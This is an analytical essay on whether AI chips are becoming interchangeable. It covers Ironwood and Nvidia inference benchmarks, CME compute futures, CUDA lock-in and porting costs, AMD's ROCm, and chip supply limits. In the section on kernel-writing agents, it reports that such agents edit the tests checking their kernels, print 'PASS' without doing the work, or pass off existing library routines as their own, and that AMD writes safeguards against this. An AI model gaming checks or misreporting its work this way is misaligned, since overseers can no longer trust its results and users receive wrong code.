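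SemiAnalysis runs InferenceX, a benchmark that measures this cost on different chips. In September 2026, it published the first independent inference results for Ironwood. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compares Ironwood with two Nvidia Blackwell chips, the B200 and the newer B300. All three ran Qwen3.5 397B, an open mixture-of-experts model, in an 8-bit format. Each request had about 8,000 tokens of random input and 1,000 tokens of output, and the same chips processed the prompt and generated the answer.

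At 100 tokens per second per user, a million tokens cost $0.181 on Ironwood, $0.222 on the B200 and $0.276 on the B300. These figures count input and output tokens together, so they aren't comparable with the prices AI companies charge for output alone. The hourly costs are SemiAnalysis's estimates for a large AI developer that buys the chips.

Ironwood's advantage varied widely with the required speed. The table converts the published results into differences in cost per token.

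| Requirement | Ironwood's cost compared with B200 | Compared with B300 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens per second per user | 34% lower | 49% lower |
| 100 tokens per second per user | 19% lower | 34% lower |
| Half of responses finished within 20 seconds | 8% lower | about 25% lower |
| Half of responses finished within about 30 seconds | higher | lower |

At 20 tokens per second per user, where Ironwood had its biggest advantage, users still waited an average of 5.41 seconds for the first token, compared with 3.75 seconds on the B200 and 2.40 seconds on the B300. For a chatbot, the longer wait might matter more than the saving.

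The advantage came mostly from price. At 20 tokens per second per user, Ironwood processed 9,364 tokens per second, only 5% more than the B200's 8,903. SemiAnalysis' *Internal vs external TCO* puts Google's own cost of running an Ironwood at $1.03 an hour. The published ratios imply that a company buying one would pay about $1.21 an hour, compared with about $1.73 for a B200 and $2.26 for a B300. The B200's hourly cost would have to fall by a third to match Ironwood's cost per token at this speed. Its purchase price would have to fall by more than a third, because the hourly cost also includes electricity and buildings.

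The result also depends on whose costs the comparison uses. At Google's own cost, Ironwood's tokens are 43% cheaper than the B200's, rather than 34%. Patel and colleagues estimated in 2025 that Anthropic would pay $1.60 an hour to rent Ironwood from Google's cloud, which would make its tokens only about 12% cheaper than those from a B200 that Anthropic owned. Customers with less bargaining power might save nothing.

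Changing the number format or how the model is served can reverse the result. Nvidia still leads when its chips run the model in a 4-bit format, though Ibarra and colleagues note that this lowers the quality of the answers. Large operators often use one group of chips to read prompts and another to write answers (disaggregated serving). Nvidia's GB300 racks, set up this way, did about 30% more work per dollar than Ironwood at medium response times. Ironwood was at a disadvantage because Google had not finished the software that would let outside customers split the work like this. But the comparison used Google's low internal cost, so the gap would be even bigger for an outside buyer.

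The choice of model probably helped Google. Its engineers picked Qwen3.5 as the first model to support and spent hundreds of hours tuning it, with software still in private testing. Some other models run inefficiently on Google's TPUs. The Ironwood TPU multiplies matrices on a 256-by-256 grid, and part of the grid does useless work if a model's matrices are narrower. In Llama 3 8B, the matrices in the attention step, which relates each token to earlier ones, are 128 wide, so that step can use at most half of the grid. In OpenAI's gpt-oss, they are 64 wide, so the step can use at most a quarter. Nvidia's chips work on smaller blocks and lose little speed at either width.

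This is good evidence that Ironwood can do some of the work Nvidia's chips do at comparable or lower cost. It's weaker evidence about the average model, because it covers a single model that one of the competitors chose and tuned. SemiAnalysis also sells the cost estimates behind the ranking, and readers need a subscription to check them in detail.

### AMD's mixed results

Shan and colleagues report that AMD has caught up with Nvidia's B200 on MiniMax M3, an open Chinese model, with the help of AMD's own serving software. As with Ironwood, the chip's maker did the tuning.

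The results for disaggregated serving are less consistent. AMD's multi-server setups often did worse than a single server or only slightly better, although on DeepSeek-R1 they processed two to three times as many tokens at the same response speed. Some combinations of optimisations worked for one model and failed for another, so a buyer can't assume that a good result on one model will carry over to the next.

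In one test, DeepSeek-R1 ran across several AMD chips and scored about 80% on a set of school mathematics problems when handling 64 requests at once, compared with about 94% at all the other request counts tested. An earlier version of the fault caused the model to produce fluent text that scored zero, which AMD fixed in June 2026. AMD attributed the remaining drop to rare rounding problems and declined to prioritize a fix.

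A benchmark that only counts tokens wouldn't detect this error. At 80% accuracy, an operator has to generate about 18% more answers to get the same number of correct ones, and usually doesn't know which are wrong. The error affected a particular combination of software and settings, so it isn't evidence that AMD's chips are generally inaccurate. But buyers have to test accuracy as well as speed when they move a model to another chip.

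### What markets for GPU-hours count as the same good

Futures markets are a practical test of whether computing power is a commodity, because a futures contract has to specify exactly what it covers. If buyers regarded all chips as interchangeable, an exchange could sell contracts for a petaflop-hour or a million tokens without naming a manufacturer.

CME Group's *Initial Listing of Two (2) Compute Futures Contracts* (2026) specifies one contract for Nvidia's H100 and a separate one for its B200. Each covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for a month, with prices in dollars per GPU-hour and expiry dates up to three years ahead. At expiry, the two sides use a rental price index from the data company Silicon Data to settle the difference in cash, without delivering any computing.

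Each contract standardises a particular model of chip, although CME Group (2026) claimed in announcing the contracts that they would turn computing into a "standardized, tradable commodity". CME lists no conversion rate even between the two Nvidia chips, and neither contract covers AMD's or Google's. According to 杨, in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本*, Silicon Data publishes a daily rental price for AMD's MI300X, but as a separate index from those for Nvidia's A100, H100 and B200.

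Exchanges can combine goods that aren't quite identical. American corn futures, for example, let the seller deliver several grades at fixed premiums or discounts. A similar contract for chips would need a fixed rate between, say, an Ironwood-hour and a B200-hour, but any fixed rate would be badly wrong for some users. In the InferenceX results, an hour of Ironwood produced as many tokens as 1.05 hours of a B200 at 20 tokens per second per user. The hourly costs worked out above imply that the rate falls to about 0.86 at 100 tokens per second per user and 0.76 when half of responses must finish within 20 seconds. It drops below 0.70 when that limit is about 30 seconds, where the B200 is cheaper. All of these rates are for one model in one number format.

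Even an hour on the same chip doesn't have a uniform price yet. Silicon Data's chief executive, Carmen Li, said in CME's announcement that two companies buying identical capacity "could pay wildly different prices" without knowing who had the better deal. A public benchmark could narrow those differences by helping customers compare cloud companies. Renting an H100 would then be more like buying a commodity, but the competition would be among the companies that own H100s and wouldn't put direct pressure on Nvidia.

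Futures on B200 rents might even help Nvidia. A cloud company that buys B200s could use them to protect itself against falling rents, which would make the purchase less risky and easier to finance. A company that buys AMD chips would have no matching contract. It could use the B200 contract instead, but it would lose money if AMD rents fell while B200 rents didn't.

None of this has been tested in practice, because trading in CME's contracts has not begun. CME had planned to start on 5 October 2026, but the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission extended its review by at least 60 days. Trading cannot now start before early 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *美期貨交易委員會延後核准算力期貨 交易所受挫*, a Taiwanese news report that relays the Financial Times. The regulator had raised concerns about price manipulation, because rental prices are opaque and a few suppliers control the market.

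Intercontinental Exchange and Architect are also developing their own contracts, according to finanzen.at's *CME startet Compute-Futures* (2026). The prediction market Kalshi may be further ahead. *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* (Bautzer, 2026) reports that CME's chief executive complained in August that Kalshi already offered a similar product, although the later Taiwanese report describes Kalshi's product as planned.

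### Which workloads come closest

The most interchangeable workloads are large batches of inference with no deadline, such as summarising an archive of documents with a popular open model in an 8-bit format. The operator can fill each chip with requests and ignore how long any one of them takes, so the choice of chip depends mainly on accuracy and cost per token. Ordinary chatbots come next, because they need a reasonable response speed but several chips can provide it. Where InferenceX has figures, the cost on Ironwood differs from the cost on the B200 by no more than about a third.

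The largest AI developers can also train their models on several kinds of chip. Google trained Gemini 3 entirely on TPUs, and Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.5 on more than one type of hardware. Developers can compare the cost of different chips by dividing each chip's hourly cost by the speed it actually achieves. Patel and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, renting Google's Ironwood TPU at $1.60 an hour, would need to reach only 19% of its peak speed to match the cost of Nvidia's GB300 running at 30% of its own peak. They estimate that at 40%, Anthropic would pay about 52% less for the same work. But Anthropic employs former Google compiler engineers, and a smaller developer might not reach 19%.

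Workloads that need very fast responses for a few users are much harder to move between chips, because they depend so much on the design of the memory. It is also much harder to move 4-bit models that depend on NVFP4, and large mixture-of-experts models that need dozens of closely linked chips. It is too early to say how easily agentic work can move. AgentX, SemiAnalysis's benchmark for such work, had no TPU results in September 2026, and its median input of 140,000 tokens is far longer than the inputs in the Ironwood test.

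Premise 2 is therefore true of a substantial part of inference and of some of the largest training projects, but not of AI computing in general. A company that runs one popular model at a steady volume may have several good alternatives to Nvidia, but one that often changes models, or doesn't yet know what it will run, has a reason to pay more for a chip that handles most models well.

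## Nvidia's software advantage and the means of moving code to other chips

A company that finds a cheaper chip still has to get its code running on it at a good speed. Premise 3 of the commodity argument is that software can make this cheap. The main obstacle is the amount of working code that depends on CUDA, Nvidia's platform of compilers, libraries and programming tools. AMD's counterpart is ROCm, which is mostly open source, and Google has its own software for TPUs.

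### How a matrix multiplication reaches the chip

In PyTorch, one short line of code multiplies two matrices, and the line is the same for every chip. PyTorch checks which kind of chip holds the matrices and passes the job to that chip's software. On an Nvidia chip, that software is usually cuBLAS, Nvidia's closed-source library of matrix routines. cuBLAS picks a kernel (a small program that carries out one calculation on an accelerator) that suits the matrices' size and number format. The driver, which controls the chip, then loads and starts the kernel.

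A good kernel is much faster than a simple one because it reads less from memory. Suppose both matrices have 2,048 rows and columns. A simple kernel reads a whole row and a whole column for each of the 2,048² entries in the answer, or 17 billion numbers. A better kernel divides the answer into 256 square tiles, each 128 entries wide. For each tile, it copies the rows and columns it needs into fast memory on the chip and reuses them for every entry in the tile. This reduces the numbers it reads to 134 million, 128 times fewer.

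The best tile size depends on how much fast memory the chip has, which block sizes its matrix units accept and how many threads it runs in step. Nvidia's chips run threads in groups of 32. AMD's MI355X uses groups of 64, but the newer MI455X uses 32, as Shan and colleagues describe. A kernel tuned for one of these chips might run on another after small changes but still waste much of the second chip's speed.

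Models also do many smaller calculations between the multiplications. If PyTorch runs them one at a time, the chip writes each result to memory and reads it back for the next step. In BERT, a language model from 2018, matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations but only 61% of the running time (Patel, 2023, *How Nvidia’s CUDA Monopoly In Machine Learning Is Breaking*). Engineers avoid much of this reading and writing by fusing several steps into one kernel, which has often meant writing the kernel by hand in CUDA.

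PyTorch 2.0, released in 2023, automated some of this. Its TorchDynamo component records the model's operations as a graph, and its TorchInductor compiler decides which to combine. Triton, a programming language and compiler from OpenAI, then generates the kernels. For an Nvidia chip, Triton produces PTX, Nvidia's low-level code, which Nvidia's driver translates into instructions for the particular chip.

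| Step | Nvidia | AMD | Google TPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model code | PyTorch | PyTorch | PyTorch |
| Recording the operations | TorchDynamo | TorchDynamo | TorchDynamo |
| Compiler | TorchInductor and Triton | TorchInductor and Triton | XLA |
| Hand-tuned kernels | cuBLAS and others | AITER and others | Pallas kernels |
| Code for the chip | PTX, then machine code | AMD machine code | TPU machine code |
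| Driver and supporting software | CUDA | ROCm | Google's TPU software |

The TPU column shows TorchTPU, Google's newest way to run PyTorch code on its chips. In principle, a model's code is the same for all three companies until it reaches the compiler. But developers write kernels by hand for the slowest steps and often call them directly from the model's code, so vendor-specific code can appear at the top of the table as well as the bottom.

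### Why users attract more users

CUDA's popularity sustains itself. Developers choose Nvidia because its libraries work, and by using those libraries they expose faults, which someone then fixes. Nvidia shipped about 15 times as much computing power as AMD between April and June 2026. If a rare fault occurred equally often per unit of computing on both companies' chips, Nvidia's users would encounter it about 15 times sooner.

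New features also tend to reach Nvidia's chips first. By 2023, PyTorch had grown to over 2,000 operators (built-in calculations), and Patel noted that developers quickly optimised each of them for Nvidia's chips but not for anyone else's. A company with a new chip had to catch up on all of them. The same now happens with whole models. Most companies that run open models use vLLM or SGLang, two open-source serving engines that schedule users' requests and run the model. According to Ibarra and colleagues, when a new model is released, the engines' first-day support is mostly for Nvidia's chips, with "passable" coverage for AMD's.

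Outside developers do much of the work on CUDA code at no cost to Nvidia. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines 7,681 code changes to llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on people's own computers. About 800 of the changes improved its CUDA code, nearly twice as many as for Apple's chips, which came second. Nvidia's engineers wrote a minority of the 800. The most active contributor was a researcher at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, working in a personal capacity.

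For *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince and colleagues ran functions from machine-learning frameworks on both Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs to test how portable the frameworks were. Many functions failed on one type of chip or ran far more slowly on it, which showed that code written in a "portable" framework could be tied to one vendor without its author knowing. The study is now mostly of historical interest because Google has since replaced the software that connects PyTorch to its chips.

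### When moving pays

A buyer should move when the saving per hour, multiplied by the hours of use, exceeds the cost of porting the code plus the cost of lost performance. Let N be the hourly cost of an Nvidia chip and R the hourly cost of a rival's. Let H be the number of Nvidia chip-hours the work needs and S the cost of porting. If the rival chip runs the ported code at a fraction f of Nvidia's speed, the work takes H/f hours on it. Moving then pays if

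(N − R) × H > S + R × H × (1/f − 1)

The last term is the cost of lost performance, which is the extra hours the buyer pays for because the rival chip is slower.

Suppose an Nvidia chip costs $2.00 an hour, the rival costs $1.40 and f is 0.9. A small company runs 64 chips all year, and three engineers, each costing $300,000 a year, would need six months to move its code. A large laboratory runs 100,000 chips and spends $50 million moving its code. These prices and porting costs are invented for illustration.

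| | Small company | Large laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chip-hours in a year | 560,640 | 876 million |
| Saving from the lower hourly cost | $336,000 | $525.6 million |
| Cost of lost performance | $87,000 | $136.3 million |
| Cost of porting | $450,000 | $50 million |
| Result after one year | $201,000 loss | $339.3 million gain |

The small company would need about 116 chips to break even in the first year. Otherwise, a saving of about $249,000 a year would repay the porting cost in under two years. But this assumes it ports its code only once. If it changes models every few months, or the rival's next chip needs different kernels, it has to pay part of S again each time.

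Lost performance can make the rival more expensive for the same work even if porting is free. This happens when f falls below R/N, which is 0.7 here. At f = 0.6, the small company would lose $187,000 a year before paying any engineers, and the laboratory would lose proportionally more. Buying in bulk spreads the cost of porting over more chips, but it doesn't help if the chip is too slow. Premise 3 therefore depends on both cheaper porting and better performance afterwards.

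### ROCm in July 2026

SemiAnalysis once gave AMD a 0% chance of closing the gap with Nvidia in AI chips. In July 2026, Shan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis raised this to "a great chance of success", if AMD supplies enough chips for testing and speeds up production of its new racks. They know AMD's ROCm software well, since SemiAnalysis uses it daily and says it reports more bugs each quarter than anyone else.

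AMD has improved most in its documentation and its published recipes, which are instructions that let other developers set up a model and reproduce a result. It has also made models run faster on a single server. In under 30 days, fixes to its kernels and to vLLM made the open model Kimi K2.5 generate text up to 18 times faster for each user. A gain that large also indicates how slow the software was before. In AMD's own tests, its AITER kernels gave a more typical gain of 8% to 20% over standard configurations.

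AMD has made progress in training too. The industry benchmark MLPerf Training measures how long a system takes to train a model to a set standard. In the June 2026 round, AMD (2026) reported that its MI355X came within 5% of Nvidia's B200 at fine-tuning Llama 2 70B and within 6% at training Llama 3.1 8B from scratch. The MI355X's results had improved by 19% and 13% in seven months. Since the chip was the same, those gains came from software, perhaps including a move to 4-bit arithmetic. Ten partner companies came within 6% of AMD's results on their own machines, which makes it less likely that the scores depended on one carefully prepared server.

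These models are modest by current standards, and AMD has less experience training across many servers. AMD says in MLCommons' *MLPerf Training v6.0 Supplemental Discussion* (2026) that this was its first round with multi-server training. Oracle trained FLUX.1, an image generator, on 512 of AMD's older MI300X chips, as many chips as Nvidia's largest entry used.

AMD's automated testing is much weaker. The most useful kind of test is a gating test, which blocks a change to the software until it passes. AMD wanted vLLM to have at least 90% as many gating tests for AMD chips as for Nvidia chips by AMD's July 2026 event. According to Shan and colleagues, AMD missed that goal after managers took chips away from the team doing the work. AMD also had none of the nightly tests that Nvidia's network cards get on Kubernetes, the system that most operators use to manage inference servers.

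AMD's engineers don't have enough of the company's own chips for internal development. AMD was adding 2,000 MI355Xs for them in July and another 6,000 chips later in the year, but even then it would have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia gives its own developers. The shortage is partly a choice, because AMD could keep more of the chips it makes instead of selling them.

Poor testing does most harm when an operator combines several techniques for serving a model across many machines. Five techniques that can each be on or off, used with four models and two number formats, give 256 cases to test. AMD's individual techniques often work, but Shan and colleagues found that some combinations fail. A memory fault ruled out one setup for a Kimi model, and another setup ran only with a standard speed optimisation turned off. Developers using CUDA have had open software that combines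 split serving with widely spread experts since early 2024, while AMD's first public recipes for doing so appeared in January 2026.

Some of the work will have to be redone for the MI455X, which has a completely different instruction set from the MI355X. Nvidia's Rubin, by contrast, uses instructions very similar to Blackwell's. In July, none of AMD's software could yet spread a model's experts widely across MI455X chips, although that ability is a main reason to buy a rack of 72. A company can therefore face switching costs even when it moves from one AMD chip to the next.

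### AgentX and the tests of August 2026

Most older inference benchmarks send a chip unrelated prompts of a fixed length. Coding agents instead call the model dozens or hundreds of times, resending the growing conversation at each turn. The chip saves time by keeping the results of earlier calculations in a cache, but the cache may outgrow the chip's memory. The software then has to move parts of the cache to the server's ordinary memory and back, and send each request to the chip that already holds the part of the cache it needs.

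In *AgentX*, Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) introduced a benchmark for this work in August. They recorded 393 coding sessions by SemiAnalysis staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They replaced the contents with synthetic text but kept the length and timing of each request and the amount of text it repeated. The median answer was 444 tokens long, a tiny fraction of the input. Each test replays many sessions at once for an hour.

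Results for AMD's MI355X depend heavily on the model and the serving engine. AMD's own engine, ATOM, is often faster than vLLM or SGLang on AMD chips.

| Model | MI355X with vLLM or SGLang | MI355X with ATOM |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | matched the B200 on vLLM per dollar until 21 August, then fell behind | quicker responses than the B200 on vLLM, but not on SGLang |
| Kimi K3 | vLLM unusable for long sessions in the first week | better per dollar than GB300 racks on vLLM for some response times |
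| MiniMax M3 | far behind Nvidia | no separate result |
| Qwen3.5 397B | Nvidia over 20 times better at 90 tokens per second per user | no separate result |
| GLM 5.3 | Nvidia up to 5 times better per dollar at 150 tokens per second per user | better per dollar than GB300 racks on part of the range |

The gaps are biggest at high response speeds, where a slower system can serve very few users, so they overstate the difference for buyers who can accept slower answers. At high speeds, though, no plausible discount would make up for the gap. If an AMD chip costs 70% as much per hour as Nvidia's and does a fifth as much work per dollar, f is 0.14. If Nvidia's chip costs $2.00 an hour, AMD's would have to cost $0.28, including electricity and the building, to match it. Quilici and colleagues conclude that Nvidia would still be cheaper for GLM 5.3 at 150 tokens per second even if AMD gave its chips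 away.

ATOM's results suggest that software causes much of the gap, because the same AMD chips do far better with ATOM on some models. But most AI laboratories don't want to use it in production because it lacks features they need. Its win on GLM 5.3 relies on an experimental measure that combines the wait for the first token with the speed of the rest. SemiAnalysis' *GLM 5.3 on AgentX* advises buyers to check the two separately before relying on it.

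A good result on one test may not carry over to another, even with the same model. In July, Shan and colleagues reported that AMD had caught up with Nvidia's B200 on MiniMax M3. A month later, AMD did badly on that model in AgentX, and Quilici and colleagues blamed AMD's managers for rewarding work on short, single prompts. One cause was that, until version 7.14, ROCm could not copy many blocks of data between a chip and ordinary memory in one batch, so vLLM had to copy them one after another. None of AMD's best MiniMax results involved moving the cache to ordinary memory, whereas all of Nvidia's best results with more than 20 simultaneous sessions did.

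Nvidia's software has failures too. Kimi K3 is too big for a single B200 server, and vLLM at first couldn't split it between servers while using speculative decoding, in which a smaller model guesses several tokens ahead. The MI355X easily beat the B200 until developers fixed this. Rankings can change within days. On 21 August, new vLLM optimisations from Nvidia and Inferact, a company that works on vLLM, moved the B200 ahead of the MI355X on DeepSeek V4 Pro. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* calls the contest "a close race rather than a settled one".

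Nvidia also led a second benchmark. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) ranks systems by how many coding agents they can serve per megawatt, and Nvidia's Blackwell systems came first in June.

### Portable compilers and frameworks

The most direct way around CUDA is a compiler that can turn the same program into fast code for any chip. In January 2023, Patel predicted that PyTorch 2.0 and Triton would permanently weaken Nvidia's software advantage. Version 2.0 cut PyTorch's 2,000 operators to about 250 basic ones, and TorchInductor reduced these to about 50. TorchDynamo could already record more than 99% of 7,000 popular PyTorch models without changes to their code.

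This made it easier to get models running on other chips, but not necessarily running fast. Triton lets a developer write one kernel for both Nvidia and AMD, but the best tile sizes differ between them. Models may also fail to run correctly. When Kimi K3 came out, AMD's Triton kernels were among those that broke down on long sessions, although the same chip had handled short prompts on release day.

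Google has tried three ways of connecting PyTorch to its TPUs through vLLM. An early prototype gathered operations into graphs for XLA, Google's compiler. The next version translated PyTorch code into JAX, Google's own framework, and Ibarra and colleagues report that the translation caused many problems. The third, TorchTPU, lets PyTorch treat the TPU as an ordinary device, so developers can reuse most of vLLM's existing code. Google planned to release TorchTPU as open source in October 2026.

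TorchTPU doesn't remove the need for TPU kernels, which engineers write in Pallas, a Google language. For example, Ironwood has a separate unit, the SparseCore, for irregular data movement. Google's engineers used it to combine the outputs of a model's experts while the main unit did other work, which raised throughput by 4% to 14% in tests with 8,000-token prompts. The code is useless on a chip without a SparseCore, and a compiler that treated all chips alike would probably never have produced this optimization.

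Hotz's tinygrad takes the portable approach furthest. In 2023 it had 12 basic operations. Some change individual numbers or combine numbers in matching positions, some find the sum or maximum of a row, and some rearrange a table without calculating anything. Matrix multiplication isn't one of them, so a chip designer doesn't have to supply it. To multiply two matrices that each have 2,048 rows and columns, tinygrad can line up every pair of numbers that has to be multiplied, multiply all 8.6 billion pairs and add up the products in groups of 2,048.

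Doing this literally would be very slow, because the 8.6 billion products would fill 17 GB of memory at 16 bits each, while the answer takes up only 8 MB. The compiler has to add each product to a running total instead of storing it, choose good tiles, and use the chip's matrix units. A small set of operations reduces the work for each new chip by leaving more of it to the compiler, which has to find the optimizations that Nvidia's engineers wrote into cuBLAS by hand. Hotz's 2023 estimate that tinygrad was about five times slower than PyTorch on Nvidia's chips suggests how hard that is.

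On AMD hardware, tinygrad's main achievement is that it doesn't depend on ROCm. Hotz wrote on his blog, geohot, in March 2025 that his company had rewritten everything between AMD's hardware and PyTorch except LLVM, an open-source toolkit that generates machine code. Developers could also run PyTorch code on this software without learning tinygrad. Hotz called CUDA "just an early ecosystem" and predicted that the MI300X would outperform the H100 with good software. He said in the same post that he had bought $250,000 worth of AMD shares, so he had a financial interest in the prediction.

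In 2025, Hotz's company announced that it had signed a contract with AMD to produce MLPerf results. It had earlier described the deal as worth $2 million. There is little sign of a result so far. AMD doesn't include the company among the ten partners it credits with submissions in June 2026, and AMD's own entries for the two language models used Primus, its in-house training framework. Hotz's small team has shown that it can replace most of AMD's software, but it hasn't yet shown that the replacement is fast enough for buyers to give up CUDA.

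### Imitating CUDA, and Nvidia's part in an open standard

Another approach is to keep the CUDA code and compile it for other chips. AMD's ROCm and MUSA, the platform of the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads, both have functions that closely match CUDA's. In llama.cpp, both companies mostly contribute short files that replace the names of CUDA functions with their own when a developer compiles the program. Lee and colleagues point out that this takes little engineering and lets AMD benefit from the program's best-maintained code.

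A translated program keeps choices that suit Nvidia's chips, such as tile sizes, so someone has to retune it to recover the lost speed. AMD also has to copy each new function after Nvidia adds it. A single missing function, such as batch copy in ROCm, can slow down a whole class of work. If developers can run CUDA code on AMD's chips, they have less reason to write anything else, which leaves Nvidia in control of the interface its rivals depend on.

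Open standards avoid that dependence, at least formally. Vulkan is a standard for programming graphics chips from any company, and llama.cpp can use it instead of CUDA. Lee and colleagues found that Nvidia's share of the changes to llama.cpp's Vulkan code rose from almost nothing before late 2024 to about half in 2026. One of these changes added support for a Vulkan extension that works only on Nvidia's chips. Another contributor immediately asked whether there could later be a version for all vendors' chips.

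Lee and colleagues see this as Nvidia steering an open alternative towards its own hardware. That is plausible, but such an extension can speed up Nvidia's chips without slowing other chips. In the switching condition, f would fall because Nvidia got faster, and the buyer would be no worse off. The study also counts code changes, which is a weak measure of how much each one matters. In addition, llama.cpp runs mostly on personal computers, where Nvidia's position is weaker than in data centres.

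Nvidia has also begun accepting AMD's code into one of its libraries. In 2025, Nvidia told SemiAnalysis that it wouldn't help AMD adapt to changes in Nvidia's communication library. A year later, the maintainers of NIXL, Nvidia's library for moving cached data between chips, agreed to consider AMD's code. They accepted the first part in June 2026, after AMD had shown that the code didn't affect Nvidia's chips. Shan and colleagues had spent April urging AMD to submit it. AMD no longer has to maintain its own copy of NIXL.

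### AI agents that write kernels

AI agents could make all of these routes cheaper by doing the porting themselves. In July 2026, Shan and colleagues reported that Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, had used Claude over a weekend to get the company's internal inference software running on AMD's chips. The account comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and software that runs on a new chip may still run slowly. But Anthropic has said it will deploy two gigawatts of AMD's chips, and it has good reason to find out whether the code works before spending that much money.

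NDTV Profit reported that JPMorgan's Michael Cembalest had cited a similar claim from an AI developer. The developer said that getting models running on AMD's chips took three days, down from 6 to 12 months a year earlier, because newer AI models were doing the engineering. The report doesn't name the developer or give any speeds. The developer could be Anthropic, in which case the two stories describe the same case.

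If the claim held for the small company with 64 chips, porting would take three engineers three days and cost about $11,000 instead of $450,000. If the rival chip ran at 90% of Nvidia's speed, the company would gain $238,000 in the first year instead of losing $201,000. At 60%, it would still lose money. Agents may therefore change the decision most for small buyers, whose main obstacle was the fixed cost of porting.

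Agents have begun to improve speed as well. AMD's GEAK agent writes and tunes kernels. A second program, Hyperloom, finds the slowest kernels in a model, sends them to GEAK, and accepts a new kernel only if the whole model runs faster. This is a good test because a large improvement to one kernel can have little effect on the model's overall speed. For example, doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 36% of the running time speeds up the model by only 22%.

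According to GEAK's own notes, it achieved a verified gain of about 21.8% for a whole model on the MI355X by rewriting a set of 8-bit matrix calculations. AMD did the verification, and Shan and colleagues don't describe an independent check. GEAK had less success with the grouped multiplications in mixture-of-experts models, where the notes show improvements stalling at about 10%. Many of the largest models depend on those multiplications.

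Agents also cheat, so some of AMD's code exists to stop them from editing the tests that check their kernels, printing "PASS" without doing the work, or passing off an existing library routine as a new kernel. Without these safeguards, an agent can report a speed-up that doesn't exist or produce a fast kernel that gives wrong answers. GEAK itself once mistakenly measured the old kernel instead of the agent's replacement.

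Wrong answers are easy to miss even without cheating. Quilici and colleagues describe a fault in SGLang that put cached data in the wrong places when one group of chips processed prompts and another generated answers. In a test of finding 128 facts in long prompts, a model found only 2 before the fix and all 128 after it. The faulty version would have scored well on a benchmark that measured only speed. Agents make thorough testing more valuable, and each agent needs chips to test its code on. AMD's shortage of chips for its own engineers therefore limits how much it can gain from agents.

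Nvidia can use the same agents. At SemiAnalysis, the equivalent of two and a half engineers use agents to get new models running on the day of release. They have used them to fix faults in AMD's software and one in TensorRT-LLM, Nvidia's serving engine. Shan and colleagues still expect agents to help AMD more than Nvidia, because AMD's compiler and most of its kernels are open for agents to read and change, and because Nvidia's larger staff matters less when agents do much of the work.

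Whether they are right depends on how close each company's software is to the limits of its hardware. Suppose two chips would be equally fast with perfect software, but Nvidia's code reaches 80% of the limit and AMD's reaches 50%. Perfect tuning would speed up Nvidia's chip by 25% and double the speed of AMD's, raising f from 0.63 to 1. But new models keep arriving with new kinds of calculation, which need newly tuned code. If Nvidia always tunes its kernels a few months earlier, f could stay below 1 for the models that buyers want most, even if both companies have equally good agents.

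Premise 3 is closest to true for a company like Anthropic, which runs a few models of its own on a very large number of chips and can write whatever kernels it needs. Smaller companies mostly run open models on vLLM or SGLang, and in August 2026 AMD's chips were often furthest behind on agentic work when running these engines. Agents can already make it cheap for a smaller company to try another chip, but until these engines run well on that chip, many companies that try it will stay on Nvidia.

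## Limits on manufacturing that all chip designers share

Premise 4 of the commodity argument is that rivals can deliver their chips in volume. Software that runs on any chip doesn't help a buyer who can't get chips from Nvidia's rivals, and Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all depend on the same few manufacturers.

### From lithography machine to finished rack

TSMC makes nearly all leading-edge AI processors, using ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. Nvidia's Rubin, Google's recent TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X all use N3, TSMC's 3-nanometre process, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines* (2026). AMD's newer MI455X uses N2, TSMC's next process.

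TSMC then joins the processor to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron in a packaging step called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate). It places the processor and memory stacks on an interposer, a layer of dense wiring that carries data between them, and mounts the assembly on a substrate. TSMC can make advanced processors in Arizona but not package them, so it flies the wafers to Taiwan, as TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* (2026) describes.

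Testing, the next step, is getting slower. Nvidia's Blackwell reportedly takes three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*.

Server makers then build the chips into racks, and the designers' suppliers differ more at this step. Nvidia makes its own switches to link the 72 chips in a rack. AMD has to buy its switches from Broadcom, the only company that sells fast enough ones. Each AMD rack also needs over 550 Broadcom chips to boost its weak signals. Shan and colleagues reported in July 2026 that AMD was producing these racks slowly. Their compute trays use loose cables like those that caused trouble in Nvidia's earlier racks. Nvidia removed the cables for Rubin, but too late for AMD to copy the change.

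| Step | Main suppliers | Concentration | Shared by all four designers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography | ASML | 100% | yes |
| Leading-edge fabrication | TSMC | 92% in Taiwan | yes |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | about 57% for the largest | yes |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC | about 90% | yes |
| Racks and switches | several | no figure | only in part |

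The percentages come from Akimitsu (2026), a study of concentration in the AI supply chain published in *Artificial Intelligence*, and they aren't equally reliable. The memory and packaging figures are estimates from the market research firms Counterpoint and TrendForce. Akimitsu calculates a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of 4,174 for memory, which matches shares of 57%, 22% and 21%. The index for packaging is 8,100, well above the value of about 4,600 that Epoch AI's shipment estimates gave for Nvidia and the other companies that design AI chips.

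The fabrication figure is the weakest. Akimitsu lists it among figures for 2025 but cites a 2021 study. It also measures Taiwan's share of production, not TSMC's, and TSMC has since begun making advanced chips in Arizona. The list of accelerators on N3 is better evidence that the four designers depend on one company.

### What a shared limit does to prices

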